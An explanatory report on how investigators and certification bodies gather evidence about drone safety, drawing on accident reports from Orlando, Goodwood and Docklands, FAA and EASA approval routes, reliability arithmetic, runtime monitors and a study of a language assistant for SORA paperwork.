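The drones had a geofence, a programmed boundary meant to keep them away from people. According to the preliminary report, the show was rotated by 7 degrees, which also brought the geofence too close to the audience. The supervisor had not updated the geofence settings either, so the geofence had the same error it was meant to guard against in the flight plan. A second person could have caught the error by measuring the distance from the geofence to the front row, without understanding the software.

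The supervisor lost control of 43 drones but let the rest finish the show, judging that the several steps needed to pause it and recover the drones would be more dangerous. That judgment may have been right. The drone that hit the boy was in the air for less than a minute, so a pause could have helped him only if it had come almost immediately.

The supervisor, who had experience with about 300 shows, told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have made the difference.

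The drones' memory cards helped investigators reconstruct the accident in detail that a supervisor watching 500 drones could not have recalled. The drone that hit the boy had climbed to about 138 feet and hovered briefly before it fell. It reached 66 miles an hour and crossed the geofence, and its last recorded speed was about 45 miles an hour.

The operator recovered about 42 of the affected drones and sent their cards to the NTSB. Police recovered another, and five more had probably fallen into the lake. The NTSB did not travel to the scene, so it relied on the company under investigation for most of the cards. Nothing in the preliminary report suggests that anyone altered them, but a tamper-evident log would let investigators check whether anyone had.

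### The emergency cut-off at Goodwood

On 4 July 2019, the crew's emergency control failed during a drone demonstration at Goodwood, in southern England. The company Alauda was showing about 200 guests the Airspeeder Mk II, a 95-kilogram scale model of a planned racing aircraft. A pilot steered the drone by hand, so the accident provides little evidence about automated decisions, but more about emergency controls, missing records and an authority's checks.

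The final report is *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). About 65 seconds after take-off, the drone levelled off without a command. The pilot told a colleague to use the "kill switch", which was supposed to stop the motors, but nothing happened.

When the drone lost its control signal, its software was designed to level the aircraft and keep the motors at their last setting. That setting was high enough to make the drone climb for more than four minutes, to roughly 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then the battery ran down and the drone fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses.

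It hit the ground with about 24,800 joules of energy. The AAIB cites a European limit of 80 joules for drones in the lowest-risk category that fly intentionally over uninvolved people. The drone in Orlando weighed about one kilogram and would have had roughly 200 joules at its last recorded speed.

The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, so a fault in the main controls would not necessarily disable it. The ground unit was a bare radio transmitter hanging from a laptop by a USB cable, and someone had to type a command to use it.

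It had two serious weaknesses:

- **No return signal.** The drone could not confirm that it was still receiving the kill switch's signal. The switch worked before take-off, but if it failed a minute later, nobody would know until they needed it.
- **Failure left the motors running.** The company had wired the switch so that a fault in it would not bring down a healthy drone. The price was that the drone could keep flying without any working cut-off.

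The AAIB thought the opposite wiring would have been safer at Goodwood, because a falling drone should have landed in an area clear of people. Neither arrangement is good enough for a delivery drone over a suburb. Its supervisor needs a warning as soon as the emergency link fails, and the drone needs a way to land without that link.

Even with a working switch, the crew would have had very little time to react. At the permitted speed of 11 metres a second and a height of 20 metres, the drone would travel 22 metres while falling. The safety zone beside the display area was 45 metres wide, so the crew would have had 2.1 seconds, the time the drone took to fly the remaining 23 metres, to notice the problem, speak to each other and type the command. Later European guidance assumes a reaction time of 2 seconds. The drone reached 25 metres a second during the display, and at that speed it would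 have crossed the safety zone even if the crew had reacted instantly.

The pilot had no speed display. The equipment for showing height and battery voltage, which the operator had promised the CAA, was also missing.

### A flight path rebuilt from video

The Airspeeder carried no flight recorder, and the rules did not require one. It carried two cameras, and other people had filmed the display. A specialist tracked objects in the video, such as runway markers, and used their known positions to calculate where the drone had been. The estimates for the low-level display were accurate to about 5 metres, enough to prove that the drone had repeatedly broken its speed limit.

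The video could not show why the radio link failed. The AAIB thought the likely causes were interference or a fault in the drone's electronics, but it had no data to choose between them. The crash had broken the radio receiver into pieces. The operator had disconnected some wires before investigators arrived and later, after the battery became warm, took it apart and disposed of it. A log of signal strength recorded every second might have shown whether the link faded or stopped suddenly.

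The operator's report to the CAA, 48 days after the accident, was also wrong. It said the crew had chosen not to use the kill switch because the drone was above the crowd, but they had tried it and it had failed. The AAIB could not find out who had written the report. If investigators had relied on it, they would have studied a decision that nobody made and could have overlooked the broken switch.

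### What the CAA had checked

The Airspeeder needed an exemption from the CAA, so its operator submitted a safety case, a structured argument that the flights would be acceptably safe. The CAA's staff found several of the design's weaknesses, noting that the drone depended heavily on the kill switch and could not return home by itself. They asked the operator to move the take-off point away from the audience and cut the maximum height from 400 feet to 67 feet.

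These limits made sense only if the equipment worked as described, and the CAA had not seen the equipment. According to the safety case, the drone had passed an assessment by Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority. The CAA asked the Australian authority for information but learned that it would need the operator's permission. The CAA went ahead using only the information the operator had supplied. The Australian authority later told the AAIB that it had made no specific assessment of the drone.

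On 3 July, the day before the accident, the CAA issued the exemption, and the operator's other Airspeeder lost power and landed hard. The operator did not report the incident. It moved that drone's control box, without inspecting the box in detail, into the drone that flew on 4 July.

Two CAA employees at the demonstration asked to attend the pre-flight briefing. The operator declined because its crew had already begun their checks, so the two watched with the guests. An inspection could have revealed the missing height and battery equipment, the exposed wiring, and the plastic ties holding important parts in place. Finding the fault in the kill switch would have required a test at a distance, because the switch had worked when the crew tried it on the ground.

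As the AAIB pointed out, the CAA would never have known that the operator was breaking its conditions if the flight had ended safely.

### Amazon's MK30

The delivery drone is more like Amazon's MK30, which carries parcels. Two MK30s crashed in rain at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024. According to press reports based on NTSB records, false readings from their lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, led the software to treat the drones as landed and shut off their motors in midair. A software update had made the false readings more likely in rain, according to the same reports.

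On 1 October 2025, two more MK30s hit a crane's boom in Tolleson, Arizona. These details come from press coverage rather than a preliminary or final report, so they are weaker evidence than the findings from Docklands or Goodwood.

The Oregon crashes show why a drone's track is not enough to explain a crash. The track would show a sudden fall, which a dead battery could equally cause. An investigator would also need the lidar reading, the software version and the test the software used to decide that the drone had landed. Height data from another sensor would matter too, because a pressure sensor reading of 200 feet would be evidence that the drone was still in the air and should keep its motors on.

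In the crane case, the important records would include the map the drones were using and what their sensors detected, since a crane can appear on a route overnight. The investigator should also ask when the supervisor learned of the first collision and whether there was still time to stop the second drone.

### The three investigations compared

| Accident | Missing from the screen | Available but missed | Intervention | Missing afterwards |
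|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwood, 2019 (final report) | Speed, height, battery voltage and the state of the kill switch's link | None identified | Kill switch failed | Flight log and the cause of the lost link |
| Docklands, 2023 (final report) | An alert for excessive wind | The wind speed | Command to hold position arrived, but the wind was too strong | Logs from drones in the water; some positions |
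| Orlando, 2024 (preliminary report and news accounts of the final one) | No warning about the unsent file in the preliminary account | The wrong centre point in the software | Supervisor judged a pause too dangerous | Memory cards from five drones |

A better screen would have helped most at Docklands, where the software already had the right number. At Goodwood, the crew recognised the emergency quickly but needed a control that worked. In Orlando, the most useful improvement would have been a check that blocked any launch with the wrong file.

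### What happened to the recommendations

The ATSB recommended that Damoda add an active alert for excessive wind. Damoda had said that this was technically possible and that it would discuss the idea for a future version, but it had not committed to adding the alert when the final report came out in July 2025, so the ATSB left the issue open. The ATSB also left open its recommendation that the operator make sure all its pilots understand new software before using it. It accepted the operator's new procedure for testing the wind at show height and closed that issue.

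The AAIB made 15 recommendations after Goodwood, most of them to the CAA. The CAA's *RPAS*, a web page of its responses, lists how each one ended. These are the most relevant to records and authority review:

| Recommendation | CAA's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Require data recorders on drones that need an operational authorisation | Guidance asks operators to consider one | Partially adequate, closed |
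| Inspect unfamiliar drones and watch a test flight before authorising them | Yes for larger, unusual drones; otherwise according to risk | Partially adequate, closed |
| Require radio surveys from operators whose safety systems depend on a radio link | No requirement to submit them; operators advised to keep records | Not adequate, closed |
| Give guidance on maps, safety zones and reaction times | New guidance published | Adequate, closed |

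A recommendation can therefore be "closed" even if the CAA did not do what the AAIB asked. The CAA was more willing to publish advice than to impose a duty, and advice would probably have made little difference at Goodwood, where the operator ignored binding conditions.

The CAA has good reason to inspect according to risk, because its staff cannot examine every camera drone in the country and many drones of the same model are nearly identical. Its position on recorders is harder to defend. The one-kilogram drones in Orlando each carried a memory card, so weight and cost are poor reasons for a 95-kilogram drone to fly without one. Like the delivery drone, the Airspeeder would fall outside the Law Commission's proposal for mandatory recorders.

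After the Orlando accident, the operator, Sky Elements, said it agreed with the NTSB's findings. It now requires two certified pilots at each show, signed checklists, independent checks of the settings and larger safety zones. It has also locked some flight settings. The Docklands operator has also moved to two approved pilots per show. A second pilot can help, but the Docklands supervisor already had a copilot, the company's chief pilot, who did not know about the wind figure either. Locked settings are more dependable because they still work when both pilots are in a hurry.

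### What accident reports leave out

Investigators examine the flights that went wrong. The Docklands supervisor had flown more than 30 shows without an incident, and the accident report alone is not enough to establish whether the wind passed the limit unnoticed on any of them. If it had done so on ten shows, the missing alert would be an urgent problem, and the accident could have happened much earlier. If it had never done so, the crew's decision to launch that evening would deserve more attention.

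Many failures also never reach an investigator. The AAIB used a survey in which 26% of drone owners had lost a drone, about half of them through a technical problem or a lost signal. It applied these figures to the UK's 106,000 registered operators in 2020 and estimated that at least 13,800 drones had come down out of control. The estimate is rough because owners who have lost a drone may be more likely to answer the survey, but even a tenth of that number would be far more than the AAIB could investigate in detail.

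Which records survive is also a matter of luck. An airliner's flight recorder has a case built to withstand fire, impact and deep water. A small drone may have only an ordinary memory card, or nothing. At Docklands, most of the logs were lost in the water. At Goodwood, the best evidence of the flight came from cameras that the operator had not mentioned in its application to the CAA.

The three investigations also provide little evidence of how well software chooses between options, because none of the drones had to pick a landing site or avoid a helicopter. More evidence may come from Sydney, where 89 drones crashed into the harbour or the ground during a show on 25 May 2026. The ATSB is reviewing video and flight data but has not yet published findings.

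An authority can learn how often supervisors miss a warning without waiting for the next crash. It could choose 20 ordinary evenings, ask a show operator for the screen recordings, and check how often the wind passed the limit while the show went on.

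## How certification bodies turn evidence into an approval

A certification body deciding whether to approve a new drone has no recordings of ordinary flights to review, so it relies mostly on design documents and on tests by the manufacturer or operator. How closely anyone else checks those tests depends on the route to approval. For a type certificate, the authority examines the design. Many European operators use a risk assessment called SORA, which requires stronger evidence for riskier flights. Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted standards.

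### The Matternet M2's type certificate

A type certificate is an authority's approval of an aircraft's design. In the United States, checks continue during production. The manufacturer must make each aircraft available for the FAA to inspect and keep the technical data the agency needs to confirm that the aircraft matches the approved design (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The usual design standards are written for aircraft with a pilot on board, so the FAA treats some drones as a "special class" and publishes criteria for each model. It relies mainly on durability and reliability testing, which the FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes as a way for applicants to show that their drones are reliable, controllable and safe.

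The M2 is a small electric drone that carries medical samples and other light loads. Matternet (2022) announced on 7 September 2022 that the M2 was the first non-military drone to receive an FAA type certificate, after a four-year evaluation.

In durability and reliability testing, the manufacturer first describes the intended flights, including the areas, heights and weather. It then flies the drone across that whole range, including difficult combinations such as a full load on a hot, windy day. The company must report every flight by a test aircraft, including any that went badly. The drone has to finish the programme without crashing, going out of control, leaving its permitted area or making an emergency landing outside a planned recovery area.

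The FAA first proposed to base the amount of testing on how many people live under the route. In its final criteria for the Flirtey F4.5 delivery drone, the FAA (2022) instead based the amount of testing on the limits of the applicant's chosen operating environment. Pilots of average skill fly the tests, because a drone that only an expert can bring back under control would be unsuitable for an ordinary control room.

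Engineers also cause failures on purpose. For example, they might switch off the satellite receiver or the control link during a flight. The FAA (2022) criteria require the applicant to show by test that a probable failure will not make the drone go out of control or leave its permitted area. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020), a proposal from the same programme, also called for tests of whether the pilot can regain control after a lost link and can safely discontinue a flight.

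It is less clear how this process covers the supervisor's screen. The FAA certifies the aircraft and treats the control station as an "associated element", for which the manufacturer supplies specifications. The aircraft must transmit the information needed for safe flight, such as battery and motor status, position and radio link quality, but it doesn't have to transmit the reasons for a diversion.

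The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) describes Wing's Hummingbird delivery drone as highly automated, with one pilot for up to 20 aircraft. When the FAA was writing the criteria, the Air Line Pilots Association asked it to include requirements on the pilot's ability to intervene, geofencing, and avoiding other aircraft and obstacles. The FAA (2024) declined, saying that these requirements were too specific for general criteria and that the criteria already covered the underlying issues.

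The FAA's answer is reasonable for a drone that flies only where something else keeps it clear of helicopters. But it means a type certificate alone does not prove that a drone avoids other aircraft well, so someone still has to check this before the drone flies near the hospital.

The flight tests could also miss a bad decision that has a harmless result. Suppose the delivery drone mistakes a bird for a helicopter, abandons the parcel run and lands safely at site B. It has not crashed, lost control or left its permitted area, so the flight would count as a success. The decision record would show the mistake, but an applicant can meet the criteria without producing one.

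### A passenger aircraft with no pilot

China's aviation authority has type-certified a much larger aircraft, the EHang EH216-S, which carries two passengers and no pilot. Staff on the ground supervise the flight. The authority published special conditions for the aircraft in February 2022 and issued the type certificate on 13 October 2023.

The special conditions cover the data link and the ground control station as well as the aircraft's structure and motors. The certificate covers the whole unmanned aircraft system, whereas the M2's covers only the aircraft. This difference could matter to a supervisor because, if the control station is part of the certified design, the authority has a clear reason to ask about a software update like the one that added the unnoticed wind reading at Docklands.

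The link and the records also matter more on this aircraft than on a parcel drone. The passengers cannot take over if the link fails, so the aircraft needs to be able to finish the flight safely by itself. After an accident, investigators would have no pilot to ask why the aircraft had turned, so its recorder would need to preserve the software's decisions as well as the flight path, ideally with a second copy on the ground.

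### What 150 flawless hours prove

An unreliable drone might, by luck, pass its flight tests without a failure. A short calculation shows how likely this is.

Suppose a drone fails at a constant average rate of *r* times an hour. The chance that it flies *n* hours without failing is:

**Chance of no failures = e^(−*rn*)**

To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5%. The product *rn* is then about 3, which gives a simple rule:

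**95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3 ÷ *n***

After 150 hours with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 150, or 0.02 failures an hour, which is one every 50 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but a drone that failed every 50 hours on average would still have about a one in 20 chance of flying 150 hours without a failure.

To bring the bound down to one failure per million hours, the drone would have to fly about 3 million hours without failing. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying ten hours a day, would need more than eight years. A single failure in that time would raise the bound to about 1.6 failures per million hours, and the fleet would need another 1.7 million hours without a second failure to bring it back to one.

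The rule also assumes that the drone stays the same and that the test hours resemble real service. A manufacturer that changes its software every few months never gets eight years of evidence about one version. The test hours may also not include the events that matter. If the delivery drone meets a helicopter about once every 1,000 hours, it has an 86% chance of meeting none in 150 hours. Its perfect record would then contain no evidence about whether it turns away in time.

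### Simulation, proof, monitors and safety cases

Simulation can supply the missing helicopters. Engineers create thousands of encounters with different speeds, heights and angles, then run each one with and without the drone's detect and avoid function. They compare the results with a risk ratio:

**Risk ratio = near collisions with the function ÷ near collisions without it**

Suppose 10,000 simulated encounters produce 500 near collisions without the function and 150 with it. The risk ratio is 150 ÷ 500, or 0.30, so the function reduces near collisions by 70%.

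The result depends on how realistic the simulation is. Suppose the real sensor misses one helicopter in ten, and the engineers left this out of the simulation. The drone gets no help in those encounters, so the number of near collisions rises from 150 to 185 and the ratio to 0.37. Engineers could find this error by using decision records from real flights to compare the distance at which the sensor first detected each aircraft with the distance in the simulation.

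Formal verification goes further, by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property in every case that the proof covers. Take a drone that must brake before it reaches a boundary:

**Stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)**

A drone flying at 20 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. If the software always brakes at least 60 metres from the boundary, engineers can prove that the drone will stop in time at every speed up to 20 metres a second, whereas test flights can only check some of those speeds.

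The proof applies only while its assumptions hold. For example, a strong tailwind might reduce the drone's braking to 2.5 metres per second squared. The drone would then need 90 metres to stop and would overshoot the boundary by 30 metres, even though the software had behaved exactly as the engineers proved it would.

NASA researchers have proved properties of the core algorithms in DAIDALUS, the agency's detect-and-avoid software. Proving properties of learned functions is harder, but sometimes possible. In 2017, Stanford researchers applied a proof tool to 45 small neural networks made for an early version of ACAS Xu. They proved some safety properties and found inputs that violated others.

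Each of those networks had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, while a camera image has millions. Proving that a camera function recognises every helicopter would also require a mathematical definition of what a helicopter looks like. For a function like this, a certification body depends more on tests and on the evidence about training data that EASA's AI guidance describes.

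A runtime monitor, described in ASTM standard F3269, is a simple program that checks a complex one during the flight and switches to a safe backup when the drone is about to exceed a limit. With this arrangement, engineers need to prove only that the monitor and the backup work, even if the complex program was produced by machine learning.

Monitors can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the complex program gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through about once in a million hours. Engineers could support those two figures by running the program for roughly 3,000 hours without a dangerous command and deliberately sending the monitor roughly 3,000 dangerous commands, all of which it catches. Testing the combined system directly would take roughly 3 million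 hours of flying.

Multiplying the failure rates of the control program and its monitor is valid only if the two fail independently. Suppose the monitor normally misses about one dangerous command in 1,000. If one in 100 dangerous commands comes from an error that also causes the monitor to miss it, dangerous commands get through about 11 times as often as they would if the failures were independent. A certification body should therefore check what the two programs share before it accepts the multiplied rate.

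A safety case brings all this evidence together. It states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the helicopter encounter, the smaller claims might be:

- The drone receives the helicopter's position in time. The evidence is range tests of the receiver.
- The software chooses a turn that keeps enough distance. The evidence is a proof and simulated encounters.
- The drone can fly that turn in the permitted wind. The evidence is flight tests.
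- If the software fails, the monitor takes over. The evidence is tests with deliberate faults.

An inspector can challenge each claim in a safety case separately, which is much easier than judging whether a drone is "safe". But a well-organised safety case can rest on a false statement. This happened at Goodwood, where the CAA accepted a safety case for equipment it had not seen.

Decision records would also help with the first claim. A range test measures the receiver in chosen conditions, but records from trial flights over the real suburb would show how late the helicopter positions arrived when buildings blocked the signal.

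### How SORA sets the amount of evidence

In a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), the operator starts with the flight rather than the drone and works out how much harm the flight could do on the ground and in the air. The result determines how much evidence the operator needs. JARUS developed SORA and published version 2.5 in 2024. The CAA has used a British edition of that version since April 2025.

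The ground risk depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below. Suppose the delivery drone is 2 metres across, flies at up to 35 metres a second and crosses a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. Its ground risk score starts at 6. The operator might subtract one point by showing that most people there would be indoors, and another by fitting a parachute that has passed suitable tests. Together these would bring the score down to 4.

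The air risk has four classes, from *a*, where other aircraft are very rare, to *d*, which includes the busiest airspace. Low flights over built-up areas outside controlled airspace normally fall into class *c*. For that class, SORA requires a detect and avoid function with a risk ratio of no more than 0.33. The simulated function would qualify with its ratio of 0.30, but not with the ratio of 0.37 that the engineers got after allowing for the missed helicopters.

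The two scores together give a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. With a ground score of 4 and air class *c*, the delivery flight is at SAIL IV. Without the parachute and the evidence about people indoors, it would be at SAIL V.

Each SAIL has a target for how rarely the operator may lose control of the flight. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2023), written for SORA 2.0, sets out who should check the design at each level:

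| SAIL | Target for loss of control | Check of the design in EASA's guidance | Evaluation of the supervisor's interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Once in 10 hours | National authority may accept the operator's declaration | Not required |
| II | Once in 100 hours | National authority may accept the operator's declaration | Inspection or analysis |
| III | Once in 1,000 hours | National authority may accept the operator's declaration | Inspection or analysis |
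| IV | Once in 10,000 hours | Design verification report from EASA | Demonstration or simulation |
| V | Once in 100,000 hours | Type certificate from EASA | Demonstration or simulation |
| VI | Once in 1 million hours | Type certificate from EASA | Demonstration or simulation, with the authority watching |

By the rule of 3 ÷ *n*, an operator relying on flight hours alone would need 300 clean hours at SAIL II, 30,000 at SAIL IV and 3 million at SAIL VI. A small company might manage the 300 hours for SAIL II. The steep increase is a good reason for the type of evidence, and not just the amount, to change as the SAIL rises.

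SORA grades a safety measure both on how good it is and on how well the applicant has proved it. EASA's guidance sets three levels of proof, or assurance, for measures that protect people on the ground. At the low level, the applicant declares that the measure is good enough, and supporting evidence "may or may not be available". At the medium level, the applicant needs evidence, such as tests, analysis, simulation or operational experience. At the high level, the authority or a body it designates checks the claim.

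The national authority approves the operation, while EASA verifies the design where the level requires it. A light UAS operator certificate can let a company authorise some of its own flights, but the company may not judge the design itself when EASA must verify it.

EASA's guidance sets stricter requirements for a drone that could stray over a crowd, even if the rest of the flight carries little risk. If assemblies of people are next to the flight area, the chance of the drone leaving that area should be below one in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure should take it beyond its safety buffer. The applicant may support this with analysis, test data or both. This flexibility is sensible because checking a wiring diagram might provide the same information much faster and at lower cost than 30,000 hours of flying.

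### The supervisor's screen in a SORA application

SORA 2.5 has 17 operational safety objectives, down from 24 in the previous version, and three of them are closely relevant to the supervisor:

- **Objective 18** covers automatic protection from human error. For example, the drone might refuse a command to fly faster than its limit.
- **Objective 19** covers safe recovery from human error. For example, the control station might warn a supervisor who sends a command with no drones selected, as happened at Docklands.
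- **Objective 20** calls for a human factors evaluation showing that the human-machine interface suits the mission. The displays and controls should not confuse the crew, tire them unreasonably or lead them into errors.

For the delivery flight at SAIL IV, objective 20 would require the operator to demonstrate or simulate use of the screen, not just inspect it in writing. In a useful demonstration, an ordinary supervisor would oversee all five drones and receive two alerts close together, with one of the proposed landing sites made unsafe. A demonstration in which an expert watches one drone make one diversion would be weak evidence.

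The authority would learn most from that exercise if the operator saved decision records showing when each alert appeared, when the supervisor opened the map and whether the supervisor caught the bad site. A signed form stating that the interface was "appropriate" would show none of this. But SORA does not prescribe decision records, and none of the objectives EASA lists is about keeping them. An applicant can meet the objectives with design documents, procedures, training records and test results.

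Authorities could ask for more evidence without changing SORA. A national authority that accepts a declaration at SAIL III may still check the operator's statements, and it could do so by asking for the decision records from ten trial flights.

### A language assistant for the paperwork

A SORA application can involve several long documents that refer to each other, and both applicants and authorities spend a lot of time finding the right passage. Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi built an AI assistant for this work with support from Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (*A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, 2026).

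The assistant uses a language model to answer questions from EASA's material on SORA and related assessments. The researchers divided this material into passages, mostly by hand, so that each matched one article or piece of guidance. For each question, the software searches by meaning and by exact words, combines the results, and sends the model up to ten passages. The model has instructions to answer only from those passages, cite them, and indicate when they are not enough.

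The researchers tested the search with three kinds of question:

| Wording of the question | Right passage among the first ten results | Answers fully supported by the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Same terms as the guidance | 100% | 50% |
| Synonyms | 100% | 25% |
| Reworked question | 75% | 50% |

The test was very small. The paper reports 15 questions, but the percentages fit 12, or four of each kind, so one answer can change a result by 25 points. Even so, the gap between the columns is concerning, because the assistant often had the right passage and still gave an answer that the passages did not fully support.

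When the search returned weak or scattered passages, the assistant tended to leave out conditions and exceptions. For example, "The authority may accept a declaration" is correct at SAIL III, but an operator at SAIL IV who read only that sentence could spend months preparing the wrong application.

In a second test, the assistant classified five example operations. It ran each question ten times and took the most common answer:

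- It was right about the depth of assessment every time.
- It was right about the initial ground risk 80.3% of the time, and the same for air risk.
- It was right about the likely regulatory pathway 66.6% of the time.

These percentages do not fit five examples either, since each example should change the result by 20 points. They are only a rough sign of which questions are hard for the assistant. The pathway is the first thing an applicant needs to know, and the assistant gets it wrong in about a third of cases, which is far too often for anyone to rely on it alone.

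The assistant gave consistent answers about the pathway 83.3% of the time but was right less often, so repetition helped less than that figure suggests. Voting across ten runs can remove a random slip, but if the assistant misreads a rule the same way each time, the vote will still give the wrong answer.

Immordino and colleagues intend the assistant to support human assessors, not replace them. They want it to refuse to answer when evidence is weak, and suggest adding a checker that flags unsupported sentences. They did not measure whether the assistant saves assessors time or whether assessors notice its errors. An authority would need both measurements to decide whether the assistant was worth using, because automation bias can affect an inspector reading a fluent answer as easily as a supervisor reading an alert.

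For each answer, the assistant stores the passages the model received, their order and the sources the answer cited. If the model provides a reasoning trace, the assistant saves it separately and does not treat it as evidence. An inspector could therefore find out whether a wrong answer came from a bad search or from the model. SORA does not require an equivalent record from the drone.

### A declaration under Part 108

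Part 108 would replace much of the FAA's review with a declaration of compliance from the manufacturer. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), the proposal relies on industry consensus standards for design, production and testing instead of the traditional type certificate. A standards organisation would write a test method, the FAA would decide whether to accept it as a means of compliance, and the manufacturer would run the tests and submit the declaration.

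The FAA already uses declarations for narrower purposes. Under *AC 89-2*, it relies on them to ensure that drones meet the Remote ID requirements. Under *14 C.F.R. § 89.535*, the agency evaluates each declaration and may request more documents before accepting it.

Declarations also cover some equipment that protects people on the ground. The eCFR's *§ 107.160 Declaration of compliance* lets manufacturers use declarations for certain flights over people. In August 2024, for example, the FAA evaluated and accepted a declaration for a Skydio X10 drone with a parachute system made by AVSS.

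A declaration under Part 108 would cover much more, because approval of the whole aircraft would depend on it. Manufacturers would keep configuration records, their test data, and safety data from drones in service, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

The proposal would also give the FAA access to facilities and data, so it could investigate a declaration in some depth. An inspector could ask for the original results of the helicopter tests, compare the software version in those tests with the one on sale, and look for failed runs that the summary left out. But these checks would happen only if an inspector decided to make them. Under type certification, a manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA about its evidence before it receives a certificate.

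A US law on small drones lets the FAA suspend or revoke an authorisation if the drone no longer matches the manufacturer's statement of compliance, according to the copy published by CustomsMobile.

Test data and configuration documents are not decision records, though operational safety data might include some if the manufacturer chose to save them. The consensus standards offer a simple way to make these records more reliably available. If a standard for detect and avoid required the drone to store what it detected and which manoeuvres it rejected, every manufacturer that declared compliance would have to provide that log, and the FAA would not need a new regulation for each kind of drone.

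The final rule may leave this possibility open. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the US Department of Transportation, told an industry event that "what's been out in the public is very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. He also said the department did not want to tie itself to particular technologies. Standards can help because a standards organisation can revise a test method without waiting for a new regulation.

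### Whether a declaration is enough

Speed is the best argument for declarations. The M2's evaluation took four years, and some manufacturers replace a model within months, so a drone may be out of production before an authority finishes a full review. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the industry association AUVSI, argues that the current patchwork of waivers and exemptions has slowed innovation.

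Some companies think Part 108 would still be too burdensome. Autonomy Global reports that experts worry the rule's airworthiness section partly returns to slow, certificate-driven processes that are poorly suited to small automated drones. The experts pointed out that existing approvals had already allowed hundreds of thousands of flights in densely populated areas.

That record is valuable, but the 3 ÷ *n* rule limits what it can prove. If drones have made 300,000 flights without a particular kind of accident, the 95% upper bound on the rate of that accident is one in 100,000 flights. A service that grew to a million flights a year could still have ten such accidents annually. The calculation also treats all the drones as one design, and a new manufacturer cannot rely on the safety record of an old one.

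Other aviation groups want the FAA to keep more control. NBAA, which represents business aircraft operators, wanted the agency to retain its existing process for judging a drone's airworthiness, which it said "should not be discarded without justification". Its members have a direct interest because they fly in aircraft that a drone might hit.

*The Fine Print of Part 108*, an Autonomy Global commentary for energy companies, warns that declarations create a problem of trust. The manufacturer is liable for its statement, but an operator may have no independent way to check it before buying 50 drones. Liability is also a weak safeguard against rare accidents, because a small company might go bankrupt before it paid for the first one.

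Even an honest manufacturer can be wrong, because its engineers may test every situation they think of and still miss one that an outsider is more likely to notice. This is the strongest reason for independent review, especially for functions whose failures will not appear in ordinary flight tests.

The best arrangement would therefore set the level of checking separately for each of the drone's functions. A declaration is enough for the lights or the parcel hook, where a short test reveals most faults and a mistake does limited harm. Someone independent should check the detect and avoid function, the choice of emergency landing site, and the monitor that backs them up. SORA already does something similar for whole flights, accepting declarations at low risk levels and requiring EASA's verification at higher ones.

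Random audits would not be adequate for those critical functions. If the FAA examined one declaration in ten, a manufacturer that made false declarations for five models would have a 59% chance of avoiding an audit on all five. For lights and parcel hooks, though, occasional audits would probably keep most companies careful.

Instead of repeating the whole test programme, an independent reviewer could choose 20 encounters that the manufacturer had not seen and run the approved software on them. One might be a helicopter rising from behind a building with the sun low in the camera's view. The decision record from each encounter would show whether the drone turned because it had detected the other aircraft or because it had mistaken something else for one.

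## What authorities learn once drones are in service

Once the delivery drone enters service, it meets real helicopters instead of simulated ones, and an authority can start counting how often it turns away in time. The accuracy of that count depends on how well the drone detects other aircraft. By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress. Most of the waivers relied on drones receiving ADS-B broadcasts from other aircraft.

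Drone companies told GAO that ADS-B was the most effective way to find aircraft that broadcast their position, often from miles away. But gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters may not broadcast, aircraft on sensitive police or military missions can switch the signal off, and hills can block it. Transportation Department officials told GAO that ADS-B alone was not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft, although the FAA, part of the same department, had accepted it for most waivers. Those approvals may still be sensible if their conditions keep drones away from places where aircraft fly without broadcasting.

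Pilots' groups want every drone to carry a second means of detection, such as a camera or microphone. One drone company objected that the extra weight would make a collision more dangerous. Researchers added that cameras confuse birds with aircraft and that microphones pick up wind and traffic noise.

These are fair objections, but a second sensor would also record aircraft that an ADS-B receiver misses because they don't broadcast their position. Instead of refitting every drone, an authority could get similar evidence by putting radar or cameras along a few delivery routes for a month and comparing their detections with the drones' logs.

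The helicopter pilot has even less information about the drone. The FAA generally bars small drones from transmitting ADS-B, partly because so many of them could crowd the frequency. Remote ID is a poor substitute. One researcher told GAO that some transmitters reach far enough for a pilot to avoid the drone, but others that also meet the FAA's standards reach only a fraction of that distance.

The FAA wants all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically, and wants the first parts of such a system working by about 2035. GAO found that the FAA's plan for drone detect and avoid listed four milestones in 2025 and 2026 and none after that. FAA officials said they had spent their limited resources on the new BVLOS rule and on waivers. GAO recommended that the FAA set out roles, costs and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

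### The FAA's monthly reports

The FAA requires monthly flight reports as a condition of some approvals for complex drone flights. According to *Supporting Statement A Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration*, an FAA filing that justifies this paperwork, the reports cover delivery and other operational flights, test flights and training flights. Operators give a total for each approval or each drone and do not have to list every flight.

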